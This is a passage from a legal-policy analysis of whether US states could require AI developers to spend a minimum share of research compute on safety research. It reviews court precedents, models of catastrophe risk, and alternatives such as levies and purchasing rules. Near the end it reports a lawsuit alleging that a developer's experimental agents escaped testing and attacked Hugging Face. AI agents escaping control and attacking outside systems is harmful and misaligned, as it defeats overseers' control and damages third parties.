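Iowa argued that the longer trucks were more dangerous. After a 14-day trial, the judge found them as safe as the 55-foot single-trailer trucks that Iowa allowed. Consolidated, the company that sued, had driven each type 56 million miles on identical routes in 1978. The single-trailer trucks had 100 accidents and 27 injuries, and the longer, double-trailer trucks had 106 accidents and 17 injuries. Each type had one fatal injury. Iowa had no study showing a statistically significant difference, and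 none of its witnesses testified that the longer trucks were more dangerous overall. The ban also made companies drive more miles to deliver the same goods, which probably caused more accidents, mostly in other states.

A floor would cost far more than Iowa's ban, but a developer would find it harder to disprove its safety benefit. Iowa lost because good accident data showed no gain in safety, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. This lack of data favours the state at first, since courts presume that genuine safety rules are valid. The farm groups in the pork case conceded that states may often act against health risks that are "imperfectly understood".

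The votes in *Kassel* also suggest more deference to states than the result does. Only four justices joined the lead opinion, which weighed Iowa's safety evidence against the burden. Justices Brennan and Marshall voted against Iowa because they thought it was trying to push traffic into other states. They also said that once a safety benefit is real, judges must accept the legislature's view of how much it is worth. The three dissenters would have deferred to Iowa. Even the lead opinion approved of a 1968 decision that upheld Arkansas laws setting a minimum crew for trains, because the Court could easily see that the crews contributed something to safety. Those laws are more like a floor on safety research than Iowa's truck ban is, since they required a minimum amount of something meant to improve safety.

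Iowa weakened its case with exemptions for local interests. Cities on its border could admit the longer trucks, so local businesses got the benefit while through traffic went elsewhere. The governor had also vetoed a bill to allow the trucks statewide, partly because it would help out-of-state competitors. A minimum research requirement that exempted any developer promising to build a data centre in the state would raise the same suspicion of favouring local interests.

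Courts defer to safety laws partly because they assume that local businesses share the burden and can lobby against an unreasonable law. A court would therefore have more reason to defer to California, where developers and their employees have plenty of political influence, than to Vermont, where almost everyone who paid for the required research would live elsewhere.

### The burden in numbers

One way to estimate the burden is to use Gan's model, but its 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety research and customers is assumed rather than measured at any developer.

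If the developer meets the floor by moving compute from capability research, safety rises to 11% of all compute and capability research falls from 50% to 44%. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Capability research would therefore run at √(44/50) ≈ 94% of its former pace.

The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. Compute doubles every six months, so research output at a given level of AI capability doubles every twelve months. The slowed developer finishes in month *T*, where 2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/0.938. This gives *T* ≈ 18.7, a delay of about three weeks. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, it would fall to 88% and the delay would be about a month.

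The developer could instead take the compute from its customers. If it kept capability research at 50% of its compute, it would have to use 12.5% for safety research, which would leave 37.5% for customers, a sixth less than before. Capability research would not slow down, but customers everywhere would get less service.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Pace of capability research | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
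|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| Floor met from capability research | 44% | 11% | 45% | 94% | About 61% |
| Floor met from customers | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100% | About 61% |
| Gan's constant customer-funded policy | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 100% | 58% |

The developer could avoid both kinds of loss by buying 7.5% more compute, which would cost about $417 million a quarter at Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026. In dollars, this is far more than the costs in *Kassel* and *Pike*. As a percentage, it is less than the 9.2% rise in production costs that the farm groups alleged, which did not persuade four justices that the burden was substantial.

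The evidence on real developers suggests a somewhat heavier burden. If safety starts at 6% of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for itself, meeting the floor from capability research would cut the pace to about 92%. Taking the compute from customers instead would also be painful. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If all the rest went to research, Anthropic would have to take nearly half of its paying customers' compute to meet the floor. The true figure is lower, because the rest also covers free users and internal use.

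Other developers may be closer to 20% or further from it. Gan collects estimates that research and development took up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The estimates don't show how much of that went to safety, so a court couldn't use them to tell how far OpenAI is from 20%.

### The benefit in numbers

Gan's policy closest to the illustrative floor holds safety research at 14.8% of all compute and takes the extra compute from customers. That share is about 23% of research compute, so the policy is somewhat stricter than the floor. It reduces the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, from 75% to 58%. The 61% figures in the table come from putting the floor's own shares into Gan's equations.

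A cut of 14 percentage points in the risk of losing control of AI would outweigh almost any delay. But the model assumes most of what a court would want the state to prove. Both the 75% and the judgement behind the model's estimate of how well safety research works come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan takes that example to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. He describes the results as consequences of those judgements, not as estimates.

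The benefit depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The floor lowers an initial risk of 25% to about 18%, and one of 5% to just under 3.5%. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the risk without any policy rises to about 98%, and a policy similar to the floor reduces it by little more than one percentage point. The model also treats all compute labelled as safety research as if it were used for that purpose. If a developer relabelled other work as safety research, the benefit would shrink, but so would the burden, since the developer would carry on much as before.

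A developer could also use Gan's results to argue that the state had a less burdensome option. His best policies spend heavily on safety early and much less later, because early discoveries reduce all the risks that follow. One of them lowers the risk to 51% at the same cost to customers as the constant policy, which a fixed 20% each year can't do. The state could answer that the better policy changes the safety share when AI reaches particular levels of capability, which an attorney general would struggle to identify. A developer might do better to propose stricter model testing as the alternative.

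### Whether a worldwide benefit is a local one

Under Pike balancing, courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but most of the people whom a minimum research requirement would protect live outside the state. How a court treats the benefits to those people could decide the case.

Suppose a floor costs the industry $5 billion a year and an AI catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of damage nationwide, spread evenly by population. If a court counts the benefit to everyone in the country, the floor must cut the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points to pay for itself. The cut must be about 0.4 points if the court counts only Californians, and 25 points if it counts only Vermonters. A law doesn't have to pay for itself to survive Pike balancing, but a small state's law would be much further from paying for itself.

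The best precedent for counting only benefits to residents is *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The Supreme Court found the law's nationwide reach an obvious burden and did not count the protection of shareholders who lived elsewhere as a benefit to Illinois. A developer would argue that a state likewise can't count the safety of people in other states, let alone other countries.

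A state has two good answers. First, a benefit to its own residents is still local when others share it. A town's rule against river pollution benefits the town even though it also protects towns downstream. Second, *Kassel* counted harm to outsiders against Iowa, whose transport director admitted that his main concern was Iowa's citizens and highways. It would be odd to count the accidents a state's law causes elsewhere against the state but give it no credit for those it prevents there. Still, the wording of the test favours the developer, so protecting its own residents remains the state's safer justification.

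Another problem is that the risk is worldwide. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that the 1997 ruling against New York's internet law rested partly on Pike balancing. One of the judge's reasons was that the law couldn't reach material posted from abroad. A Chinese developer with no staff or customers in California could likewise ignore a Californian floor, and an accident in its laboratory might still hurt Californians. The floor would reduce only part of the risk, though a large part if the leading developers are American.

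### Floors that conflict

Suppose New York requires developers to use 20% of their research compute for safety and Illinois requires 25%. If no project counts in both states, a developer needs to use 45% to comply with both laws. Each percentage point of compute that counts in both states reduces that total by one point, to a minimum of 25% if both states count the same research.

In Gan's model, a developer that met a 25% floor by moving resources out of capability research would work at 91% of its former pace and finish the period about a month late. At 45%, it would work at 78% of its former pace and finish nearly three months late, and most of that burden would come from the conflict between the definitions.

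In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois safety law over such a conflict. The law required trucks to carry curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. The guards cost only about $30 a vehicle, but a truck crossing between states with different rules might need two to four hours of work to change them. The work could also be dangerous if the truck was carrying explosives.

Until a second state acts, a conflict is only a possibility, and the four justices who saw no substantial burden in the pork case refused to rely on speculative harm. This argument would therefore be weaker against the first state to enact a minimum than against the second. The second state could protect its law by accepting any research that counts under the first state's law. Only one of the two states needs such a clause. If Illinois accepts whatever New York counts, the developer can do 20% that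 satisfies New York and another 5% that satisfies Illinois, for a total of 25%.

Home-state floors conflict less often because each covers only research directed by staff in that state. A developer that directed 80 units of research from California under a 20% floor and 20 units from Washington under a 25% floor would have to do 21 units of safety research, 16 for California and 5 for Washington, even if the two states had no shared definition of safety research.

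### Requiring the research to take place in the state

Legislators might want to create local jobs by counting only safety research done in the state toward the minimum. Courts would probably strike down such a law. The Supreme Court treats laws that force companies to move work into a state as almost automatically invalid, and in the pork case it read Arizona's melon-packing order in *Pike* as an attempt to protect local packers from competition.

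A state defending a discriminatory law must show that it has a legitimate purpose and no neutral way to achieve it, which is a stricter test than the weighing of burdens against benefits that applies to neutral laws. Maine met this test in 1986 for its ban on imported baitfish, because the fish carried parasites and nobody had a reliable way to inspect for them. California couldn't make a similar argument for requiring safety research to be done in the state, because a discovery made in Texas would protect Californians just as well as one made in Oakland.

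Even a floor without an explicit local preference can have this effect. The home-state clause suggested earlier requires 20% of the research compute directed by staff in California to go to safety. Suppose a developer directs 80 units of compute for capability research from San Francisco and 20 units for safety research from London. Safety gets 20% of its research compute overall but none of the compute directed from California. To comply, the developer would have to direct some safety research from California or move capability research out of the state, so a challenger could compare the clause to Arizona's packing order.

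California could fix this by regulating only the capability research directed from the state while accepting safety research from anywhere. The clause might read:

> A large frontier developer shall devote at least one unit of research compute to safety research, wherever that research takes place, for every four units that its staff in this state direct to capability research in a calendar year.

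The developer with its safety team in London would exactly meet the requirement, because its 80 units of capability research in California require 20 units of safety research. It would have no reason to move anyone to California, and a rival with all its staff there would face the same ratio.

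## Earlier state minimum-spending laws and the property and speech objections

State and local governments have already required some companies to spend a minimum amount on a public purpose. Maryland and San Francisco passed laws in 2006 setting minimums for employers' health spending. New York passed a minimum-spending law for nursing homes in 2021, and Massachusetts voters approved one for dental insurers in 2022. A trial judge blocked San Francisco's law in 2007, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2008. Only Maryland's law stayed struck down, because of a federal statute rather than a constitutional limit on what states may require.

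| | Minimum | What counts | If the company falls short | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, employers with 10,000 or more workers in the state | 8% of wages paid in Maryland (6% for non-profits) | Health spending that federal tax law treats as deductible | It pays the difference to the state, or a $250,000 penalty if it refuses | Struck down in 2007 |
| San Francisco, employers with 20 or more workers (50 for non-profits) | $1.17 or $1.76 for each hour worked, depending on the employer | Almost any payment for workers' health care, including payments to the city | It can pay the difference to the city | Upheld in 2008 |
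| New York, nursing homes | 70% of revenue on residents' care, including 40% on staff who work with them | Set categories in each home's yearly cost report | It pays the difference to the state | Upheld on its face in 2024 |
| Massachusetts, dental insurers | 83% of premiums | Dental care and work to improve its quality | It refunds the excess to customers | In force since 2024 |

### Two health spending laws under one federal statute

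Maryland's legislators aimed their law at Wal-Mart. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007), only four employers had at least 10,000 workers in the state. Johns Hopkins University already met the lower standard for non-profits. The grocer Giant Food, which lobbied for the bill, already spent more than 8% of its payroll on health care. Legislators rewrote the definition of wages so that the law would not affect Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor with many well-paid staff. That left Wal-Mart, which spent about 7% to 8%.

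Wal-Mart's trade association sued under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which regulates the benefit plans that employers choose to offer. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans, so that a company can run one plan for the whole country. Maryland argued that its law did not force Wal-Mart to change its plan, because the company could pay the state instead.

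Two of the three judges didn't think this was a real choice. They reasoned that Wal-Mart would get nothing for paying the state but could recruit and keep staff more easily by spending the money on its workers, so any reasonable employer would enlarge its plan. Judge Michael dissented because he thought paying the state was a valid way to comply that didn't affect the plan.

San Francisco also let employers pay the government, but in return their workers got free or discounted membership in a city health programme, or an account that reimbursed their medical bills. Fletcher (2008), in *Golden Gate Restaurant Association v. City and County of San Francisco*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that this gave employers a realistic alternative to changing their health plans. By May 2008, 734 employers had chosen to pay the city on behalf of 12,900 workers, although he didn't rely on this.

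Fletcher saw no inconsistency between the two rulings. Gibson Dunn (2009), the law firm that had represented the retailers in Maryland, thought that they conflicted and that the Supreme Court had become more likely to take up the issue. The Court declined to hear the San Francisco case in 2010, so both rulings stand.

A federal AI law could create the same dispute if its wording were as broad as ERISA's. If Congress overrode every state law that relates to AI development, the illustrative 20% floor would fail even under the San Francisco ruling, because a developer could comply only by changing its research. A law limited to a short list of subjects, as the FRONTIER Act is, might not override the floor.

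A state could try to protect its minimum from a broad federal law by letting developers pay instead of doing the research. If the minimum were 20 of a developer's 100 units of research compute and the developer gave only 6 to safety, it could pay the market price of the missing 14 into a public research fund. Maryland lost because Wal-Mart would never have chosen to pay, but a developer that is short of chips might, since it would keep all 94 units of its capability research. The state would need evidence of this, because a developer could swear that it would do the research itself, as Wal-Mart swore to the court that it would spend the money on its workers.

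Two other parts of the rulings are less helpful to a state. Fletcher stressed that San Francisco's ordinance "does not look beyond the dollar amount spent", whereas a research floor has to distinguish one kind of research from another. The Fourth Circuit worried about record-keeping, because Wal-Mart ran its health plans nationally and didn't track spending by state, and other places were writing spending rules that differed from Maryland's. Anthropic, which doesn't assess its compute by individual workload, could make a similar complaint if several states set floors. That complaint would matter much more if Congress had said it wanted a single national standard.

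### Nursing homes and insurers

New York's nursing home law more closely resembles a floor, because it limits how a company divides its resources and offers no alternative way to comply. *Residential health care facilities; minimum direct resident care spending* (New York State Senate, 2024) relies on the cost reports that homes already file. It counts laundry, meals, physical therapy and the barber shop as residents' care, but not management, rent or debt payments. Only 85% of the cost of agency nurses counts, which gives homes a reason to employ their own. A home must also hand over any surplus of more than 5% above its expenses. The health commissioner can excuse a home that could not comply because of exceptional circumstances.

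Judges rejected all three lawsuits that nursing homes brought. In the largest, *Home for Aged of Little Sisters v. McDonald* (2024), 250 operators and three trade associations sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York. The judge dismissed claims that the law took property, imposed excessive fines, denied due process and equal protection, and conflicted with federal law, according to Public Citizen's *New York courts reject challenges to nursing home patient protection laws*. Edelman (2024) reports that an association of 180 non-profit and government homes had lost a nearly identical case in state court two weeks earlier.

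In the third case, *Grand S. Point, LLC v Bassett*, 130 nursing homes sued. Thousands of the state's nursing home residents had just died in the pandemic, and Mackey (2024), writing for a state appeals court, concluded that the legislature could reasonably believe spending more on care would protect other residents. The homes disagreed with the percentages, but Mackey left those to the legislature.

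The state has been slower to enforce the law than to defend it. LeadingAge New York's *DOH Requests Financial Data from Hospital-Based Nursing Homes* (2025) shows that in September 2025 the health department was still asking some homes for their 2023 figures to check whether they had complied. The nursing home industry has filed detailed accounts with the state for decades, but a state that set a minimum for AI safety research would start without such accounts from developers.

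Insurance has the most established spending minimums. Federal law makes health insurers spend at least 80% of premiums on care and on improving its quality, or 85% for large employers' policies, and refund the difference to customers if they spend less. It also lets states set higher minimums, and New York requires 82% for individual and small-employer policies. Massachusetts requires dental insurers to spend at least 83%, so one that collected $100 million in premiums and spent $75 million on care would have to refund about $8 million.

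Even insurers and their customers argue about what counts toward the minimum. Customers of Blue Shield of California claimed that it had inflated its ratio by including money it paid to settle disputes over medical bills, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit sided with the insurer. An insurer can also meet its minimum by paying higher prices for the same care. Similarly, if a law counted only compute, a developer could meet its minimum by running safety experiments wastefully.

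### Why AI developers are a harder case

The states had several legal advantages in these industries that they would not have with AI developers. New York licenses every nursing home, and most of the homes' revenue is public money from Medicaid and Medicare, according to the health workers' union 1199SEIU. When homes challenged cuts to Medicaid rates, the same state appeals court rejected their claim that the state had taken their property and pointed out that they had voluntarily joined a price-regulated programme, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Reimbursement Cuts for Profit-Making Nursing Homes Did Not Violate Takings*. AI developers don't need a licence to do research, and most of their revenue comes from private customers.

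The spending was also local. Maryland counted wages paid in Maryland, San Francisco counted hours worked in the city, and New York counts the revenue of nursing homes in New York. None of these laws set a company's spending nationwide, as the illustrative floor would. Insurance laws are further protected because Congress has lifted the dormant Commerce Clause's limits on state regulation of that industry.

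Health care is also easier to recognise than safety research. Maryland could borrow its definition from the tax code, and New York from its cost reports, but nobody has kept accounts that separate safety research from capability research in a standard way.

Finally, residents and policyholders pay for the care that these laws require, so the laws partly ensure that customers get what they paid for. Most people who would benefit from safety research pay the developer nothing. A minimum for safety research therefore needs a different justification, closer to the one for pollution rules, which make companies spend money to protect bystanders. The health cases are good authority for setting a spending percentage, but they offer little support for applying it to a company's research nationwide.

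### Whether a floor takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. New York nursing homes claimed that the spending rules were an improper "taking", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *250+ New York nursing home owners file lawsuit to block staff requirements*. Developers would probably make the same claim about a law requiring a minimum amount of safety research.

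Developers' most useful precedent is a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on raisins. A federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year, for the government to sell or give away, and the Court ruled that this was a taking. A developer would argue that a floor sets aside a fifth of its research compute in the same way. The state has a good answer, because the growers lost ownership of their raisins, while a developer would keep its chips, choose the experiments and own the results.

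A law that only restricts how owners use their property is much less likely to be a taking. Courts consider the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. That test comes from a 1978 case in which New York City had blocked an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

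The economic harm from a floor looks modest compared with losses that courts have accepted. On Gan's assumptions, a developer that met the floor by moving resources out of capability research would do that research about 6% more slowly. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on making bricks in a residential area, although one brickyard owner said it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

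Developers have a better argument that the law would upset their expectations, since they may have spent billions of dollars on chips before the legislature acted. In 1998 the Court blocked a federal law from making a company pay for retired miners' health care when it had left the coal business in 1965. But that law attached a new cost to decisions made decades earlier, and only four justices called it a taking. A safety-research minimum that took effect a year or two after enactment would apply only to future research, and developers could plan their purchases around it.

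A minimum-spending law would be easier to challenge in court if it counted only published research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, because trade secrets are property too. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Massachusetts could not require tobacco companies to hand over their ingredient lists under a law that let the state publish them. A state could reply that each developer chooses which projects to count, so it can keep its secrets and publish other safety work. This argument would be weaker if publishing most useful safety research would reveal how the developer's best models work.

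### Due process and fines

Due process adds little to a developer's case. It limits a state's power to punish conduct in other states, but otherwise requires only that a business regulation have a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Mackey quoted New York's highest court, which had called laws that fail this test "vanishingly rare in modern jurisprudence". A state would not have to prove in court that 20% is better than 10% or 30%, although such evidence could help the state under Pike balancing.

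A vague definition would be riskier, because due process also entitles people to fair notice of what a law requires. If a statute required "safety research" without defining it, a developer could reasonably argue that it could not tell whether it was complying. The state could publish examples and let developers ask for a ruling before starting a large project. Courts tolerate imprecise business rules more readily when companies can get an answer in advance.

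Large fines would raise an objection under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids fines grossly out of proportion to the offence. New York nursing homes that spend too little owe exactly the shortfall, and Mackey declined to consider whether that was excessive before the state had fined anyone. Fines under a safety-research minimum would be harder to defend, because they might have to be several times the shortfall to deter violations if the state rarely detected them.

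### Whether research is speech

In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech under the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have also treated computer code as speech. A developer could argue that its experiments produce information, and that requiring research on catastrophic risks favours one subject over others. Laws that regulate speech based on its subject usually have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply.

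The state would reply that running experiments is conduct, even if people later write about the results. Drug companies must test medicines for side effects before selling them, and nobody treats a clinical trial as forced speech. A minimum research requirement would not tell researchers what to conclude. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut off federal money to universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, because it regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech.

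This is a strong reply, though no court appears to have ruled on a law that sets how much of a company's research must go to one subject. The reply could be weaker if a state counted work on making models less biased or less likely to spread misinformation as safety research, because a developer could say that the state was promoting its own side of a political argument. A definition limited to catastrophic risks would give a developer much less to object to. Requiring publication would also be a problem, because the state would be forcing the developer to speak.

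### Whether the state can make developers report the share

The annual certificate is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the 20% duty because it requires the developer to say something. Three court decisions set out most of the relevant law.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is the most helpful precedent for a state. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to include that fact. Under the ruling, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have accepted other purposes too, such as protecting health.

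In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion was a controversial subject. A developer's certificate would differ on the first point, because it would be about the developer itself.

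*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the biggest obstacle for California. State law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The reports went beyond ordinary commercial facts, because a company had to take a position on which posts belonged in politically charged categories. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

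A developer would argue that "safety research" is also a contested category, and that certifying a 6% share would amount to calling itself reckless. In 2015 another federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from manufacturers that objected to telling the public their products had not been found "conflict free".

The state would answer that its certificate requires only the total compute, the safety share and the method of counting. The statute would define safety research, so the developer would not have to adopt the definition as its own view or say whether it thinks its models are dangerous. A state could strengthen this answer by calling the category "qualifying research" and letting developers add their own explanation. If filings were confidential, a developer also could not say that the state was making it criticise itself in public. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon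 law that requires drug makers to report pricing information to the state, which gives states more support.

The certificate also differs from California's social media reports because it would help enforce a rule, by showing whether the developer had met the 20% minimum. Governments routinely require records that show whether a company has obeyed a valid rule, such as emissions reports and tax returns. The social media reports did not enforce anything, because California had set no standard for how platforms should treat extremism or disinformation.

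A law that required only disclosure could not rely on that argument. It would be easier to defend under the dormant Commerce Clause than a required minimum, because it would not change the developer's research, but it would be more vulnerable to a speech challenge.

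## State purchasing, levies, lawsuits and charity law as other routes to a floor

A state that doubted its power to require safety research could try to get it by refusing to buy from developers that do too little, taxing them, suing them, or using its attorney general's authority over charities. These routes avoid some of the objections to a direct mandate, but most reach fewer developers.

| Route | Developers it would bind | What the state needs |
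|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Those that want the state's business enough to comply | A purchasing rule |
| Levy | All large frontier developers with enough sales or research in the state | A tax law |
| Lawsuit | The defendant | A judgment or settlement |
| Charity law | OpenAI | A transaction that the attorney general can challenge |

### Buying only from developers that meet the floor

California could tell its agencies to buy AI models only from developers that devote at least 20% of their research compute to safety. The dormant Commerce Clause restricts states when they regulate a market, but under the market participant exception it largely doesn't apply when they buy or sell in one. South Dakota, for example, owned a cement plant, and during a shortage in 1978 it put its own residents ahead of customers in other states. A Wyoming concrete company sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court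 ruled for South Dakota, reasoning that private businesses may also choose their customers.

The exception has a limit. When Alaska sold timber from state land, it required buyers to process the timber partly in Alaska before shipping it elsewhere. A company that exported logs to Japan sued, and Alaska lost in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984). Four justices reasoned that Alaska participated in the timber market but was using its contracts to control a different market, timber processing.

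A purchasing rule that covered all of a developer's research would have the same weakness, because the state would be buying access to a model while its contract governed experiments on products it never buys. A narrower rule would be legally safer. In 1983 the Supreme Court let Boston require that at least half the workers on construction projects it paid for be city residents, because those workers were in effect working for the city. California could similarly require a minimum amount of safety research on each model it buys, though developers could evade the rule by relabelling research.

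A purchasing rule that falls outside the exception could still be lawful. A court would judge it like any other state law, and a company-wide rule would face much the same arguments as a market-state floor.

The exception also does not protect state purchasing rules from federal statutes. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the policy as "tantamount to regulation", because Wisconsin was using its purchases to add to the punishments already in federal law. No federal statute governs how developers divide their research compute, so *Gould* is not yet an obstacle. It could become one if Congress passed a broad AI law without protecting state purchasing, although the White House framework would leave states in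 control of their own use of AI.

Purchasing also gives a state little leverage over the largest developers. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic would have to redirect about $1.56 billion a year to reach 20%. If each redirected dollar cost the company 50 cents in lost value, complying would cost it $780 million a year. A company that made 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would need almost $2 billion a year in sales to states to cover that cost. Twenty states that each spent $100 million a year with one developer could offer that much, but a single state probably couldn't.

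A developer already close to 20% would comply more readily, so the rule would have the least effect on the companies that devote the smallest share to safety. Agencies also often get AI models through software and cloud companies. In those cases, a state would have to make its supplier impose the condition on a developer the state has no contract with, which would take the state further from the ordinary role of a buyer.

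### Taxing developers that do too little

A levy would reach more companies. The state could charge each large frontier developer for the gap between its safety spending and 20% of its research spending. A developer could avoid the charge by spending that 20% on its own safety research.

Courts judge state taxes on interstate business by a test from *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi tax on a company that trucked new cars to dealers. A tax must meet four conditions:

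1. The business has a substantial connection to the state.
2. The state taxes only its fair share of the activity.
3. The tax does not discriminate against interstate commerce.
4. The tax is fairly related to what the state provides.

The connection is easy to show. In 2018 the Court let South Dakota collect sales tax from online shops that had no premises there, if in a year they sold more than $100,000 of goods or services in the state or made at least 200 sales there. Every large frontier developer probably sells that much in almost every state.

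Apportioning the tax takes more care. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research compute, including $600 million on safety. The 20% minimum would be $2 billion, leaving a shortfall of $1.4 billion. If California customers account for 10% of the developer's worldwide sales, California could tax 10% of the shortfall, or $140 million. Vermont, with perhaps 0.1% of sales, could tax $1.4 million. If every state used this formula, their shares would never exceed 100% in total, which is one way courts check that a tax is fair.

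Apportionment weakens the developer's incentive to fund safety research. Another dollar of safety research would save the developer 10 cents of California tax but, in the earlier example, would cost it 50 cents in lost capability research, so the developer would pay the tax and change nothing. To change that decision, California would have to charge more than $5 for each dollar of its share of the shortfall, and a court would then be more likely to treat the levy as a penalty.

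California could instead apportion the levy by where staff direct the developer's capability research. If staff in California direct 80% of it, the state could tax $1.12 billion of the shortfall. Another dollar of safety research would then save the developer 80 cents in tax, more than the 50 cents it costs, so the developer would comply. Vermont couldn't use this formula, because hardly any frontier research happens there. A developer could also escape the tax by moving its researchers.

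If New York taxed the same company by its sales, the two states would tax some of the same shortfall. The Supreme Court has tolerated such overlaps. In 1978 it upheld Iowa's method of dividing a company's income by sales alone, though most other states used a different method. But it has rejected formulas that give a state far more than its share. In 1931 it ruled against North Carolina for taxing as much as 85% of a leather company's income, when the company had presented evidence that about 17% came from the state.

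To avoid discriminating against research done in other states, the credit must cover safety research wherever it takes place. New York once gave companies a tax credit that grew with the share of their exports shipped from the state, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1984. A credit only for safety research done in California would probably fail for the same reason.

The last condition is less demanding than it sounds. Montana taxed coal at up to 30% of its sale price, and buyers in other states bore most of the cost because about 90% of the coal left Montana. The Court upheld the tax in 1981. The justices asked whether the tax was tied to how much coal a company mined in the state, and refused to decide whether the rate was too high.

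A levy could also conflict with the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which forbids states to tax electronic commerce in ways that they don't tax similar business done by other means. A developer that sells access to its models online would invoke the act against a levy on AI companies alone. The state could answer that it was taxing research, not online sales, and that answer would be stronger if the levy depended on where the research was done. In California, a new tax also needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. The state's highest court once let legislators impose a fee by simple majority on companies responsible for lead contamination, to pay for screening and treating children, but in 2010 voters limited which fees can pass that way.

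Developers would normally have to challenge a state tax in state court, because Congress has barred federal trial courts from blocking such taxes. That bar might not cover a levy meant to change behaviour. In the Wal-Mart case, the Fourth Circuit treated the payment to Maryland as regulation and let the federal lawsuit go ahead.

Like a mandate, a levy with a credit needs a definition of safety research and reliable accounts. The state could avoid most of that work by dropping the credit, charging every large frontier developer a modest percentage of its research spending, and spending the proceeds on safety research. The money could go to universities as grants or to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 set up a consortium to plan. But outside researchers would often lack access to the developers' unreleased models, and the levy would not raise the share of any developer's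 own research spending that goes to safety.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also sue a developer under laws that don't mention AI. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. He relied on two older laws instead of SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort, such as a factory polluting a river.

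California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". Hundreds of agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has told his office that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says these facts made the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing misleading. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

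California is seeking an injunction, an order to remove the nuisance (abatement), the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Those remedies do not include a minimum for safety research.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

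The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire reports, they would owe $88 million. Misleading statements could add much more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. But California reserves the money from such penalties for enforcing consumer protection laws, so it would not pay for safety research.

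### How abatement money could pay for research

Abatement is the remedy most likely to lead to safety research. Under this remedy, a court can order a defendant to remove a hazard or pay for its removal. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies that had sold or promoted lead paint to put $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

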